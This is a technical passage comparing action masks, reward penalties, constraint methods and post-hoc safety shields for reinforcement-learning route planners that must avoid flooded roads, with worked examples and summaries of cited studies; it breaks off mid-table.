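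It is unclear how often this happens in practice. On a San Francisco road map small enough for the values to fit in a table, Chandak and colleagues found that masked Q-learning did about as well as their own policy-gradient methods. In two other tasks, which needed function approximation, it was less steady, and in one of them it ended with a clearly worse policy. But Boutilier and colleagues report using masked deep Q-networks successfully for online advertising and recommendations. Kalweit and colleagues used one to choose lane changes in a traffic simulator, where it outperformed both reward shaping and masking only when choosing an action. Developers who mask a deep Q-network should at least watch for estimates that keep growing in size. On the example network, an estimate of −1,000 would have to be wrong, because no trip can be worth that.

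### Masks and penalties in a strategy game

Huang and Ontañón made the best-known early comparison of masks and penalties, using a simple strategy game in which the program chooses a unit on a square map and gives it an order. The program received a reward of 1 each time it harvested resources and each time it brought them back to base. It could select any cell on the map, but usually only two units could carry out orders. The chance of picking a usable unit at random was therefore 12.5% on the smallest map (4 × 4 cells) and about 0.35% on the largest (24 × 24).

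One group of programs trained with a mask, while others received a penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for every invalid order. Each training run lasted 500,000 steps, and the table shows average returns over four runs. A return of 40 counted as solving the task.

| Map size | Trained and tested with mask | Best of the four penalties | Trained with mask, tested without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 40 | 33.5 |
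| 10 × 10 | 40 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

The mask worked on every map, while penalties worked only on the smallest one, where only a penalty of 0.01 reached 40. On the larger maps, most of the penalised programs learned to avoid invalid orders but hardly learned to harvest anything. Their main difficulty was finding rewards. On the 10 × 10 map, the masked programs received their first reward after about 250 steps, while the penalised ones took roughly 8,000 to 17,000. The largest penalty seems to have discouraged exploration altogether.

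These results probably overstate the advantage for a route planner. A road junction has three or four exits, and perhaps one is flooded, so a planner that chooses at random still makes a legal move most of the time. The game's invalid orders also achieve nothing, whereas a flooded shortcut in a simulator may save 4 minutes. The experiment is better evidence of how quickly a program learns when most of its options are useless than of how it treats a forbidden option that would save time.

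The last column of the table is more relevant to floods. When the researchers removed the mask after training, the programs kept some of their learned behaviour, but they lost between 16% and 57% of their return and issued many invalid orders. The mask was also incomplete. It covered the choice of unit and of attack target but not the details of each order, so even the masked programs could give some invalid orders.

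### Why training without a mask goes wrong

In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) explain part of the difficulty. They argue that a planner without a mask learns to avoid actions even where they are allowed.

Suppose a planner chooses between left, straight on and right, and the left turn is flooded at every junction it visits early in training. If the penalty is large enough, each update lowers the score of "left" at those junctions. Because the planner uses one network for all junctions, the update also lowers the score of "left" at a junction it has not yet reached, where the left turn is dry and is the only way to the destination. By the time the planner gets there, it hardly ever turns left.

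The paper's theorem describes how severe this becomes. It has two conditions:

- At every state visited so far, the invalid action is worse than the best valid one by some margin.
- The network represents the new state in a way that overlaps with its representation of the visited states, so that a change in one carries over to the other.

If all actions start equally likely and both conditions hold until the planner first reaches the new state, the probability of the now-valid action there is at most e^(−K)/n, where n is the number of actions and K is the total amount by which the updates have lowered the action's score at that state. With three actions, the probability of a left turn starts at 33%. It is at most 1.7% after a total fall of 3, and at most 0.08%, or about once in 1,200 visits, after a fall of 6. Many training methods add a bonus for keeping choices varied, which eventually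 stops the decline but does not prevent it. The proof assumes a simplified network in which only the last layer learns.

The researchers measured the effect in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, using the action "descend", which is possible only on a staircase. Without a mask, the probability of choosing it on a staircase fell from 2.3% to below 0.01% within 50 million steps, and stayed below 1% for more than 100 million steps. With a mask, it stayed between about 50% and 100%.

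The planners without a mask eventually recovered. After a billion steps, the largest network scored 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with one, a difference of only 4%. In a simpler version of the game, it did slightly better without the mask. Suppression mainly slowed learning in these experiments, which would explain why the much shorter runs in Huang and Ontañón's game looked so much worse, though the two games differ in many other ways.

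Whether floods meet the theorem's first condition depends on the size of the penalty. With the 3-minute penalty in Case 1, the flooded road is still the better choice at A, so training raises its score. Suppression is a danger only when the penalty is large enough to make the flooded road the worse choice. Even then, it is probably mild in a planner that chooses directions, because most left turns are dry even in a storm. It would be worse in a network with a separate output for each road in the city, where the planner might avoid an underpass on a dry day because it flooded in nearly every training storm.

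### Teaching the network to predict the mask

Masking avoids suppression but doesn't teach the network the rule. Zabounidis and colleagues compared the network's internal representations of states where an action was valid with those of states where it was not. In masked training, the two correlated at about 0.8 or higher, so the network barely distinguished between them. It didn't need to, because the mask already blocked invalid actions.

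Their remedy is to add a second task, which they call feasibility classification. For each action, an extra output of the network predicts whether the action is currently valid, and training compares the prediction with the true mask. The policy still uses the true mask during training. Afterwards, if no true mask is available, the program permits the actions that the classifier rates as more than 50% likely to be valid. The most successful version gives more weight to errors that would change the policy's behaviour, so a mistake about an action the planner would never choose counts for little.

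The scores for the largest network in Craftax were:

| Training method | Tested with true masks | Tested with predicted masks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No mask | 43.9 | 43.9 (uses no mask) |
| Mask only | 45.6 | −0.9 |
| Mask and weighted classifier | 48.8 | 43.2 |

The −0.9 came from meaningless predicted masks, because the network trained with only a mask had never learned to predict one. The partial decline in Huang and Ontañón's experiment is more informative about a planner that loses its mask. Zabounidis and colleagues put the loss from using predicted masks at 2%, by comparing 43.2 with the 43.9 of the network that never had a mask. Compared with the 48.8 that the same network scored with true masks, the loss is about 11%. The classifier also raised the score with true masks from 45.6 to 48.8, but two smaller networks showed no gain.

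A flood planner could use a classifier of this kind as a backup when its label feed fails, but not as a hard constraint. The classifier was 99% accurate in a game where the program can work out from its inputs which actions are valid. A flood planner often can't tell from its inputs whether a street is under water. Even if only 1% of the segments that a classifier passed as dry were flooded, and the errors were independent, about 18% of 20-segment trips would meet water.

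### A supply planner that uses a mask

Research on disaster logistics also uses masks, but to enforce a different rule. In *Expanding Reinforcement Learning Modeling Capabilities in Emergency Supply Distribution via Action Masking*, Milani, Arnold and colleagues (2023) train a planner that sends supplies from one hub to between three and five areas. At each of six time steps, it decides how many units each area receives. Its reward falls as transport costs and shortages rise. The mask removes every combination of deliveries that adds up to more than the hub has in stock. With three areas, there are 36 possible combinations, and the mask leaves 18 of them if the hub has 3 units.

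This is close to an ideal use of a mask. The program knows the stock exactly, so the mask contains no label errors. Sending nothing is always allowed, so the planner always has a permitted action. A vehicle in a flood has neither advantage, and the model does not include road closures.

The mask kept every decision within the stock limit but did not ensure good decisions. The researchers compared their Q-learning planner with a simple rule that tries all combinations two steps ahead and picks the best. The planner did 5% better than the rule on the smallest problem, about as well on the next, and 4% to 33% worse on the rest, with the largest gap at five areas. An even simpler rule that looks only one step ahead beat the planner on every problem with four or five areas. It took less than five minutes, while the planner trained for up to two hours. As with road search, a developer should compare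 a masked planner with a conventional method before adopting it.

### What the mask guarantees

A correctly programmed mask guarantees that the planner never chooses a segment that the mask forbids at the moment of choice. This holds throughout training and real use, whatever the network has learned. The vehicle may still take a slow route or never arrive, as in the endless trips between S and A.

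Keeping the vehicle out of water takes more. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out the conditions under which masks and related methods give a hard guarantee. On roads, they amount to the following:

- The mask never permits a segment that is really flooded. It may forbid some dry ones, which costs time but not safety. Wrong "dry" labels break this condition.
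- The model behind the mask covers everything that could make a permitted segment unsafe. B–G takes 8 minutes to drive, so a mask that checks only the current label would permit it even if water were due to cover it in 3 minutes.
- The trip starts at a place with at least one safe road onwards.
- Every permitted segment leads to a place that also has one. In Case 3, A→C is dry at minute 2, so a mask based on current labels permits it. Under this stricter condition the mask would forbid it, because it leads to the dead end at C.

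Two programming errors can undo the guarantee even when all four conditions hold. One is to draw Q-learning's random training moves from all roads instead of only the permitted ones, which bypasses the mask. The other is to apply softmax at a junction where every road is forbidden. If all three scores there are −100,000,000, softmax gives each road a probability of one-third, and the program sends the vehicle down a flooded road at random without any error message. The program must therefore check that at least one road is permitted before it applies softmax, and developers have to decide what the vehicle should do if none is.

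## Can a penalty in the reward enforce the rule?

A penalty lets the planner take any road but reduces its reward for taking a flooded one. A mask restricts only the current choice, whereas a penalty also lowers the value of earlier choices that lead towards water. In Case 3, where a mask based on current labels permits A→C, a planner that has received the penalty on C–G during training can learn to turn round at A or to avoid A. Whether it does depends on the size of the penalty and on how well training has worked.

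### How large the penalty has to be

Each minute of travel on the example network reduces the return by 1, so the penalty can also be expressed in minutes. Let P be the amount subtracted each time the planner enters a flooded segment. In Case 1, the flooded route S-A-G has a return of −5 − P and the dry route S-A-C-G has a return of −9, so the dry route is better if P is more than 4. In Case 2, the threshold depends on where the vehicle is.

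| Situation | Best dry route (minutes) | Quickest route through water (minutes) | P must exceed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Case 1, from S | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Case 1, from A | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Case 2, from S | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Case 2, from A | 14 | 3 | 11 |

A penalty of 9 keeps a vehicle at S out of the water in Case 2, because S-A-G then totals 5 + 9 = 14 and S-B-G totals 12. But for a vehicle at A, driving through the water totals 3 + 9 = 12 and turning back totals 14, so it drives through. A vehicle can be at A because its trip started there, because the labels arrived late, or because A-G flooded after it left S. A developer who tests only trips from S with correct labels would not notice the problem.

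A fixed penalty therefore has to exceed the largest time saving from any place and time that the vehicle can reach. On this network the largest saving is 11 minutes, and a penalty above that is also enough for Case 3. In a city where the only dry detour leads over a distant bridge, the saving could be an hour. If no dry route exists and the vehicle has to arrive, even a huge penalty changes nothing, because every route incurs it.

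These thresholds apply to the optimal policy, which training may not reach. With P = 12, turning back from A in Case 2 is better by only 1 minute (−14 against −15), so a neural network whose estimates are off by 2 minutes can easily choose the wrong road. With P = 30, the margin grows to 19 minutes. If the planner learns probabilities, softmax never gives an available road a probability of exactly zero. When the flooded road's score is 5 below that of the only alternative, the planner still picks it about once in 150 visits, unless the program always takes the most probable road.

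### Penalties when the flooding is uncertain

The calculation so far assumes that the planner can tell which roads are flooded. Suppose that in Case 1 A–G has a 10% chance of being under water, and the vehicle cannot find out before entering it. Taking A–G saves 4 minutes but adds an average penalty of 0.1 × P, so P has to exceed 40 to keep the vehicle away. If the chance is 1%, P has to exceed 400. In general, the penalty must exceed the time saved divided by the added chance of a violation.

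A penalty of 12 is enough for all three cases when the labels are correct, but it lets the vehicle take this shortcut whenever the chance of water is below one third. A mask can close every road whose flood risk exceeds a chosen limit, such as 1%, however long the detour. Under a penalty, the acceptable risk rises with the time saved.

The evacuation planner in *GREAT-EER* uses both a mask and a penalty. The mask blocks invalid moves, and a plan that exceeds the time limit earns zero reward, which works as a penalty that grows with the number of people the plan would have rescued. This reward can still favor a risky plan. A plan that would rescue 100 people but has a 5% risk of running late has an expected reward of 95, which is higher than the reward for a plan that is certain to rescue 94.

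### Bounds that hold for any map

Nobody can list every saving in a large city by hand. Two groups have derived penalties that are large enough without such a list.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) consider states that resemble dead ends, such as a car moving too fast to stop for a pedestrian, and assume that a violation follows within H steps. They also assume that each action has only one possible result and that the planner can never leave an unsafe state, where it loses a fixed amount K at every step.

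Their proof compares the best that can happen after an unsafe action with the worst that can happen after a safe one. After an unsafe action, the planner may collect the highest possible reward, r_max, for H steps before the losses begin. After a safe action, it can always go on collecting at least the lowest reward, r_min. With a discount factor γ, the safe action has the higher value whenever

K > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

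Suppose a step lasts one minute, so that r_min is −1 while driving and r_max is 0 after arrival. With the values from their experiments, γ = 0.99 and a horizon of 10 steps, K has to exceed 1.11. This loss recurs at every step, so it adds up to 1.11 / (1 − 0.99), or about 111 minutes. A much smaller penalty would be enough for the example network. The formula doesn't use the map, so it has to allow for a safe vehicle that drives around forever, whose driving time adds up to 100 minutes after discounting. The other 11 minutes make up for the discounting of a penalty that can arrive up to ten steps late.

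The first assumption removes much of the difficulty. Thomas and colleagues note in a footnote that safety is essentially trivial when each action has only one possible result and all states fit in a table. They were mainly interested in robots with continuous movements, and extended the proof to planners that use a learned model to predict the results of their actions. The extended proof requires the model to give a set of possible next states that always includes the real one, and the planner to judge each action by the worst state in that set. Their practical algorithm uses the average prediction because using the worst case limited exploration too much, so the proof doesn't fully cover it. In simulations where robots had to move without falling over, they report that the algorithm had far fewer violations than several other methods and performed about as well.

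Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, allow actions with random results. They derive what they call the Minmax penalty from two properties of the environment:

- The diameter is the largest expected number of steps before the trip ends, from any state and under any policy that is certain to end it.
- The controllability measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For each pair of policies, they take the state where the two differ most in their chance of ending safely. The smallest of these differences is the controllability.

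Read literally, the second definition gives zero whenever two policies are equally safe, as with the two dry routes in Case 1, so it makes sense only for pairs that differ in safety. With that restriction, controllability is 1 when the results are certain.

The Minmax penalty is the range of possible rewards multiplied by the diameter and divided by the controllability. If the lowest ordinary reward is worse than this, that reward is used as the penalty instead. The formula applies the earlier rule, time saved divided by added risk, with the worst possible value for each part. If the controllability (the smallest difference in safety between two policies) is 0.2, the penalty has to be five times as large as on a map without randomness. In a four-state example, Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that a penalty based on the diameter alone failed in some settings, while one based on controllability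 alone did better.

They prove that with any penalty larger than the Minmax penalty, the optimal policy has the lowest possible chance of reaching an unsafe state, whatever the other rewards are. That chance may not be zero. They also state that any smaller penalty leads to unsafe policies, but Case 1 is a counterexample. The longest trip there is the 14-minute detour from A through S and B, so the Minmax penalty is 14. If entering water ends the trip, a penalty just above 7 is enough, because the best dry route from A takes 7 minutes. In Case 2, the same detour is the only dry route from A, and the threshold is exactly the Minmax penalty of 14.

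### Learning the penalty during training

The diameter and the controllability are hard to measure, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues have the program estimate the penalty as it learns. The program records the lowest and highest rewards and state values so far. It sets the penalty to the lowest value minus the highest, or to the lowest reward if that is lower, and applies it whenever the planner enters an unsafe state. The estimate leaves out controllability, but in a random environment, accidents lower the values of states near the danger, which widens the gap between the lowest and highest values and makes the penalty harsher.

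The same feedback could keep raising the penalty at a dead end. Suppose the penalty is 20 and the vehicle in Case 3 is on A→C, one minute from C, with no way to avoid the water. This state is worth −21, so the penalty rises to 21, which lowers the value to −22, and the cycle continues for as long as training visits this state. If the worst state still offered a reasonable chance of escape, the penalty would settle.

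Their first test was a small grid with a wall, a goal and a patch of lava. The agent earned 1 at the goal and lost 0.1 per step, and on a quarter of its moves a random action replaced the chosen one. Among fixed penalties between 0 and 5, small ones led to policies that ended in the lava, and large ones slowed learning. The learned penalty gave a good balance between safety and learning speed. When the researchers made the moves more random, the learned penalty grew, but the agent still failed more often because it started right next to the lava.

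The second test used Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. In the modified task, a robot had to reach a goal among several hazards, and any collision ended the attempt. Robots trained with standard learning, or with either of two methods that limit the average cost, collected high rewards but kept crashing fairly often. The learned penalty greatly reduced crashes but also lowered rewards. Part of the difference probably comes from the set-up, because the other methods were trained with a reward of only −1 for a crash. The experiment shows that a suitable penalty can be learned in a complex task, but not that it beats a well-chosen fixed penalty there.

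### When a car can drive on through the water

In both proofs, an unsafe state ends the trip, but a car may drive through a flooded segment and continue to its destination. If the reward otherwise counts only travel time, the required penalty is smaller when the car can continue. At A in Case 2, a car that drives through needs another 3 minutes, so the penalty must exceed 11. If the trip ends when the car enters the water, those 3 minutes are not counted, and the penalty must exceed 14. On the example network, a penalty that is large enough when flooding ends the trip is therefore also large enough when cars can drive on.

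If the simulator ends the trip in the water and the penalty is too small, the planner can lose fewer points by entering the nearest flood than by completing a long drive, even if the flood lies in the wrong direction. Suppose each minute of driving loses 1 point, the destination is 30 minutes away, and a flooded side street is 1 minute away. With a penalty of 20 points, ending the trip in the side street loses 21 points, while reaching the destination loses 30. A large reward for arriving prevents this, because the planner does not receive it if the trip ends early.

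If the car can keep driving after it enters a flooded segment, the reward for arriving doesn't discourage a flooded route when a dry one is available, because both routes earn it. But where every route is flooded, the planner has to choose between crossing water and not arriving. If arrival is worth 100, the planner will cross one flooded segment unless the penalty exceeds roughly 100.

A planner whose training trips all ended at the first flooded segment has also never learned what to do after entering one. In real use, it may enter water because of a wrong label and then have to choose between another flooded segment and a dry turning. If the simulator lets trips continue, the penalty has to apply each time the planner enters a flooded segment, because a penalty applied only once per trip would leave all further flooded segments unpenalised. Even then, the total penalty depends on how the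 map divides the roads, since a flooded street split into five short segments incurs five times the penalty of the same street mapped as one segment.

### What goes wrong with a very large penalty

A penalty of a million minutes would satisfy every bound above. It can also prevent the planner from learning anything useful.

One reason is that planners make random moves during training. Suppose a planner in Case 1 picks a random road on 10% of its decisions. It then enters A–G by accident on about 1 in 30 visits to A, which lowers its reward by an average of P/30 per visit. The route through A is normally 3 minutes faster than the route through B. Once P exceeds about 90, a planner that learns from its own returns does better by avoiding A, although the optimal policy goes through A. Ordinary Q-learning avoids this error because its update assumes that the best action follows. Other planners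 may return to the route through A if developers gradually reduce the random moves, but only if the planners still try that route often enough.

Large penalties also make small differences between routes harder to learn. In the policy-gradient example from the first section, a return 3 minutes better than usual raised a road's score by 0.2. With the same step size, a single penalty of 1,000 would lower it by about 67. Methods such as proximal policy optimisation limit such large changes, and many programs rescale the returns first. But after rescaling, the 3-minute difference between two dry routes may be too small to affect learning.

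The planner may even learn not to travel. Suppose it is allowed to wait, and a trip that never arrives counts as 30 minutes when time runs out. Early in training, the planner needs 12 minutes on average and enters water on 10% of its trips. With a penalty of 1,000, setting off averages 12 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 112, so waiting is better at 30. Once the planner stops moving, it no longer gathers the experience it needs to find a dry route. On a network without a waiting action, driving back and forth between S and B has the same effect. Something similar may explain why the largest penalty in Huang and Ontañón's strategy game seemed to discourage exploration.

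If some risk remains on every road, refusing to travel can be optimal. Suppose a 20-minute route has a 2% chance of water, as in the earlier example with imperfect labels, and failing to arrive counts as 60 minutes. If P is the penalty for driving into water, travelling is worthwhile only when 20 + 0.02 × P is less than 60, so the vehicle will not travel if the penalty is above 2,000. More training would not change that, because refusing to travel maximizes the expected reward.

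### Why reward shaping cannot forbid a road

Developers often add rewards for progress, so that the planner doesn't have to reach the destination by chance before it learns anything. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, showed how to do this without changing which policy is best. Each state s gets a number Φ(s), called its potential, and every step from s to s′ earns an extra

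F = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

On the example network, let the potential of each junction be the negative of its dry-day travel time to G: −5 at S, −3 at A, −8 at B, −4 at C and 0 at G. There is no discounting, so γ is 1. Driving from S to A earns −3 − (−5) = 2 extra, which cancels the 2 minutes of driving. Driving from S to B earns −8 − (−5) = −3 extra, for a total of −7 after subtracting the 4 minutes of driving. The reward for the first move therefore already indicates that A is the more promising direction.

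Over a whole trip, the potentials of the intermediate junctions cancel, leaving only those of the start and end, so every route from S to G gains 5. S-A-G goes from −5 to 0, S-A-C-G from −9 to −4 and S-B-G from −12 to −7. The ranking stays the same, so this kind of shaping can speed up learning but cannot move a dry route ahead of a flooded one.

Giving the flooded stretch of A–G a very low potential, say −23, doesn't get round this. Entering it from A then subtracts 20 from the reward, but leaving it at G adds 23, so the total is still +3. Ending the trip in the water doesn't help either, because the theorem requires a potential of zero in every final state. To forbid a road, the developer needs a penalty that isn't cancelled later in the trip.

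Liu and colleagues cite this theory for the reward of their storm-surge planner, but its rewards for progress do not have the required form. A step closer to a shelter earns 2, and a step away loses 1. One step away and one step back therefore earn 1, while a true potential would give zero. Without discounting, this halves the penalty for detours that first lead away from the shelter, since the step away and the step back together lose 1 instead of 2. That may help the planner go around water, but it also changes which route is best.

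### Limiting the average number of violations

Instead of choosing a penalty, developers can choose how many violations they will accept and let training find the penalty. This is the expected-cost constraint from the first section. The usual method treats the penalty as a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which rises while the planner exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (average entries per trip − limit))

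The step size η determines how quickly the penalty changes. Between updates, the planner learns with λ as its penalty for each flooded segment.

In Case 1, a planner limited to one violation per 100 trips can achieve an average travel time of 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 9 = 8.96 minutes by using the flooded road on exactly 1 trip in 100. A planner that never enters water takes 9 minutes, so the violations save an average of 2.4 seconds per trip. This trade may make sense for a delivery company that pays for late parcels if the water is harmless, but it is hard to justify when carrying passengers.

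The multiplier doesn't produce this mixture by itself. Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 0.1 and the planner finds the best route after every update. At first it takes the flooded road on every trip, so λ rises by 0.1 × (1 − 0.01) = 0.099 each time. After 41 updates λ passes 4 and the planner switches to the dry route. λ then falls by only 0.001 per update, so it takes about 60 updates to drop below 4. From then on, roughly one update in 100 produces a planner that always takes the flooded road, and the rest produce one that never does. The average over training meets the limit, but a developer who saves the policy after one of those rare updates gets a violation on every trip. A policy that meets the limit exactly has to choose at random between the two routes, which are equally good when λ is 4.

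The limit also does little to control who bears the risk. Each violation saves 4 minutes in Case 1 and 7 in Case 2, so if trips are split evenly between the two cases, the planner uses its whole allowance on Case 2, where 2% of trips go through water. Across a city, violations would concentrate in districts with the longest dry detours.

With a limit of zero, λ never falls, and it rises as long as any violations occur. The method then acts as a growing penalty, with the drawbacks of large penalties described above. In the Safety Gym test, Nangue Tasse and colleagues set the limit to zero for both methods that restrict average cost, and report that this value worked best. Both methods still crashed fairly often, so a limit of zero in training does not show that the finished planner will have no violations.

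### What flood planners penalise and what they measure

The penalties in Liu and colleagues' planner depend on the depth of the water and on the type of road. They divide the depth into five classes, combine these with three classes of road to get a risk level, and assign a penalty to each level. Put together, their settings give the following penalties for entering one 16-metre cell:

| Water depth | Main road | Secondary road | Minor road |
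| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| up to 15 cm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15–50 cm | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 50–120 cm | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 1.2–3 m | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| over 3 m | 16 | 32 | 32 |

A main road under 2 metres of water carries a penalty of 8 per cell, equal to the basic penalty for eight further steps, or 128 metres. No car can use such a road, but the penalty is low because the risk assessment is based on how much damage water does to roads, and it treats main roads as the sturdiest. The researchers expect real depths to be lower than their simulated ones, because the simulation leaves out drainage, but shallower water would not make these penalties suitable for vehicles.

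Their planner also uses masks, though not to close flooded roads. One mask removes redundant moves and cells without roads. Another restricts the planner to a corridor around a rough path, which a simple search finds on a coarser map. As they describe it, this search ignores water. If the rough path runs through a flooded district and the dry detour lies outside the corridor, the planner cannot take it, however large the penalty.

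Liu and colleagues trained the planner on three simulated typhoons and tested it on a stronger one that flooded almost half of the area. They report five measures: the share of routes that match the best route, two measures of how far the other routes deviate from it, the overlap between the planned and best routes, and the distance from the end of the route to the shelter. None of these is a count of entries into flooded cells, so the paper gives no violation rate. The 668 out of 1,000 routes that matched the best route may include flooded ones, because the best route can cross water when the penalty is low enough.

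Li and colleagues penalise junctions near floodwater, using a logarithm of the distance to the nearest point with more than 9 cm of water. They assume that floodwater spreads at 1 metre per second and that people need 10 minutes to get away, which implies a safety distance of 600 metres. The penalty is zero at that distance and reaches its maximum of 1 at 300 metres, so a junction under water gets the same penalty as a dry one 300 metres away.

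This reward discourages the planner from entering a flooded neighbourhood, but once it is there, the reward gives it no reason to prefer dry junctions to flooded ones. It could also discourage the planner from arriving. If the last five junctions of a trip, including the destination, all lie within 300 metres of water, the planner receives a total penalty of 5 for them and a reward of 1 for arriving. It receives no penalty for driving around a dry district until time runs out. The researchers add rewards for exploration and for following expert routes, which may prevent this. They write that a "do not get flooded" bottom line restricts their planner, but the reward they describe contains no such rule, and the mask they describe rules out only turns that don't exist.

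Li and colleagues' safety score is the average distance between the junctions on a route and the nearest flooded point. Across 16,000 sampled routes in Houston, their planner generally kept further from the water than Dijkstra's algorithm. But an average can hide a violation. A route with 19 junctions 500 metres from the water and one junction in it scores 475 metres, while a route that stays 300 metres away throughout scores 300. Li and colleagues state that their planner does not pass directly through flooded points, but they give no violation rate in the main text. The comparison also favours their planner, because Dijkstra's algorithm often went through flooded points, and deleting those points from the graph first would have prevented this.

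## What does a check after the planner's decision add?

A planner trained with a penalty can still choose a flooded road if the penalty was too small or training went wrong. A post-hoc check stops the vehicle from acting on that choice. The check needs only the planner's output, so developers can add it to a planner whose code and training they cannot change.

### Replacement, projection and route rejection

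For a planner that chooses one segment at a time, the usual check is replacement, which swaps a forbidden segment for a permitted one. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), the planner ranks a list of actions, and a check called a shield takes the first permitted one. The shield chooses an action outside the list only if every listed action is unsafe. At A in Case 1, if the planner ranks A–G first and A→C second, the shield chooses A→C.

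Other replacement methods pick a permitted action at random or use a fixed fallback, such as stopping. Random replacement works badly for route planning. If the planner in Case 1 always heads for A and then proposes A–G, a random replacement sends it to C half the time and back to S the other half. The average trip then takes 13 minutes instead of 9.

Projection replaces a command with the nearest permitted one. It suits continuous quantities such as speed. Suppose a vehicle may cross water too shallow to count as flooding, but only at up to 10 km/h. If the planner outputs 30 km/h, the check lowers the speed to 10 km/h. Projection makes little sense for choosing a road at a junction, because neither A–C nor A–S is "nearer" to A–G in any useful way.

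If the planner produces a complete route before departure, the check can reject the whole route and ask for another:

1. Read the latest flood labels and forecasts, and start with an empty list of refused segments.
2. Ask the planner for a route that avoids the refused segments.
3. Follow the route on the map, adding up the driving times. Test whether each segment connects to the previous one and stays dry from the moment the vehicle enters it until it leaves.
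4. If every segment passes, accept the route.
5. Otherwise, add the first segment that fails to the list and return to step 2, up to a fixed number of attempts.
6. If the attempts run out, delete the flooded segments and run a shortest-path search that tracks arrival times.
7. If the search finds no route, report this and keep the vehicle where it is.

In Case 2, the planner might propose S-A-G and then S-A-C-G. The check rejects both, and the planner then proposes S-B-G, which passes. The vehicle is still at S, so the rejections add some computing time but no driving time, and the trip takes 12 minutes. In Case 3, the check rejects S-A-C-G if it has the forecast, because the vehicle would enter C–G at minute 5, after the water has reached it.

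Some planners cannot accept a list of refused segments and can only draw another route at random. If such a planner picks the same flooded route 95% of the time, five attempts will all produce that route 77% of the time, and the search will have to take over. Developers should record how often the search supplies the final route. If it does so on most flooded days, the learned planner contributes little on those days.

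The check also accepts slow routes. In Case 1, it would pass the 12-minute route S-B-G, although a 9-minute dry route exists. Running the search every time and comparing the two travel times would reveal this.

### When a check and a mask choose the same road

If the program always takes the highest-scoring road, a mask and a check that substitutes the highest-scoring permitted road make the same choice, given the same scores and labels. At A in Case 1, both select A→C. If the program instead samples a road from the policy's probabilities, the result depends on how the check replaces a forbidden road. The table uses the scores from the masking example, where A–G had a probability of 0.665 before masking.

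| Method | Probability of A→C | Probability of A–S |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mask | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| Draw from the policy again until the road is permitted | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| Replace with the best-ranked permitted road | 0.910 | 0.090 |
| Replace with a random permitted road | 0.577 | 0.423 |

The planner never takes A–G under any of these methods. They differ in how they divide A–G's probability between the other two roads, which affects the data the planner collects during training.

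A check can also need less computing time than a mask. A mask has to test every available action, while a check tests the proposed action and, if that fails, has to find only one safe alternative, as *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. The difference hardly matters at a junction with three exits, but it matters more if each test requires a new run of a flood model or if the planner chooses among thousands of complete routes.

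### The refusal loop

A check added after training can send the vehicle back and forth forever, just as a mask added after training can. In Case 2, a planner trained on dry roads drives to A, where the check blocks both onward roads and sends the vehicle back to S. The planner's values have not changed, so it heads for A again. Each round trip takes 4 minutes.

The fault is easy to overlook because the check works correctly on every trip. A policy that chooses at random would eventually escape. If it picks S–B on 10% of its visits to S, it makes nine useless round trips on average, and the journey takes 48 minutes.

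*Constraint-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Spieker, 2021) explains that the planner receives no signal when an outside program overrules it, so it may propose the same action the next time it reaches the same state.

One remedy is to store the check's refusals outside the policy. Once the check has refused every onward road at A, the program can also close S–A until the labels change. The vehicle then returns to S and takes the route through B, for a total of 16 minutes instead of 12. A check that looked several segments ahead would refuse S–A at the start.

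Another remedy is to train the planner with the check in place. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) compares shields applied during training with shields added afterwards, on tasks including cruise control and an oil pump. Agents trained with the shield learned near-optimal strategies within its limits. When the shield was added only after training, an agent's strategy could conflict with it, and each intervention then hurt performance more.

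### What the planner learns from a replaced action

When the check replaces an action during training, developers must decide which action the learning algorithm should credit with the result. Suppose the planner in Case 1 proposes A–G, the check sends the vehicle along A→C instead, and the vehicle reaches G after 7 minutes.

- **Proposed action:** The algorithm records that choosing A–G led to a return of −7. This is accurate as long as the check remains in place. But A→C is also worth −7, so the planner has no reason to stop proposing the flooded road.
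- **Executed action:** The algorithm credits A→C with −7. The estimate for A–G never changes, and if it was −3 after training on dry roads, the planner goes on proposing A–G.
- **Proposed action with a penalty:** The algorithm credits A–G with −7 minus a penalty. With a penalty of 1, A–G is worth −8, and the planner learns to propose A→C itself.

Developers can also use both records, crediting the executed action with the real return and the proposed one with the penalised return.

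The penalty can be much smaller when there is a check. Without one, it had to exceed the time saved by driving through water, up to 11 minutes on the example network. With the check, proposing the flooded road saves no time, so any penalty above zero is enough in this example. The penalty also removes a possible incentive to rely on the check. If replacements come from a shortest-path search that finds better routes than the planner, a planner without a penalty could do best by proposing flooded roads so that the search replaces them.

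Crediting the proposed action can also break the refusal loop in Case 2 if the planner's state includes the flood labels. After enough trips, the planner learns that both A–G and A→C lead back to S. It then values S–A at −16, as it would with a correctly trained mask, and chooses S–B. Crediting only the executed action does not correct the estimates for A–G and A→C. Q-learning would keep using them to value S–A unless its updates included only the permitted roads, as in masked Q-learning.

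The sources differ on which action the planner should learn from. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the part of the program that estimates values should learn from the executed action, not only from the proposed one. Krasowski and colleagues found that training on executed actions can seriously harm performance. They used proximal policy optimisation with a fixed set of commands to train a simulated drone to hold its position. The check replaced unsafe commands with random safe ones. The table shows the results after training, with scores closer to zero being better.

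| What the algorithm learned from | Average score | Steps on which the check intervened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposed action | −0.13 | 2% |
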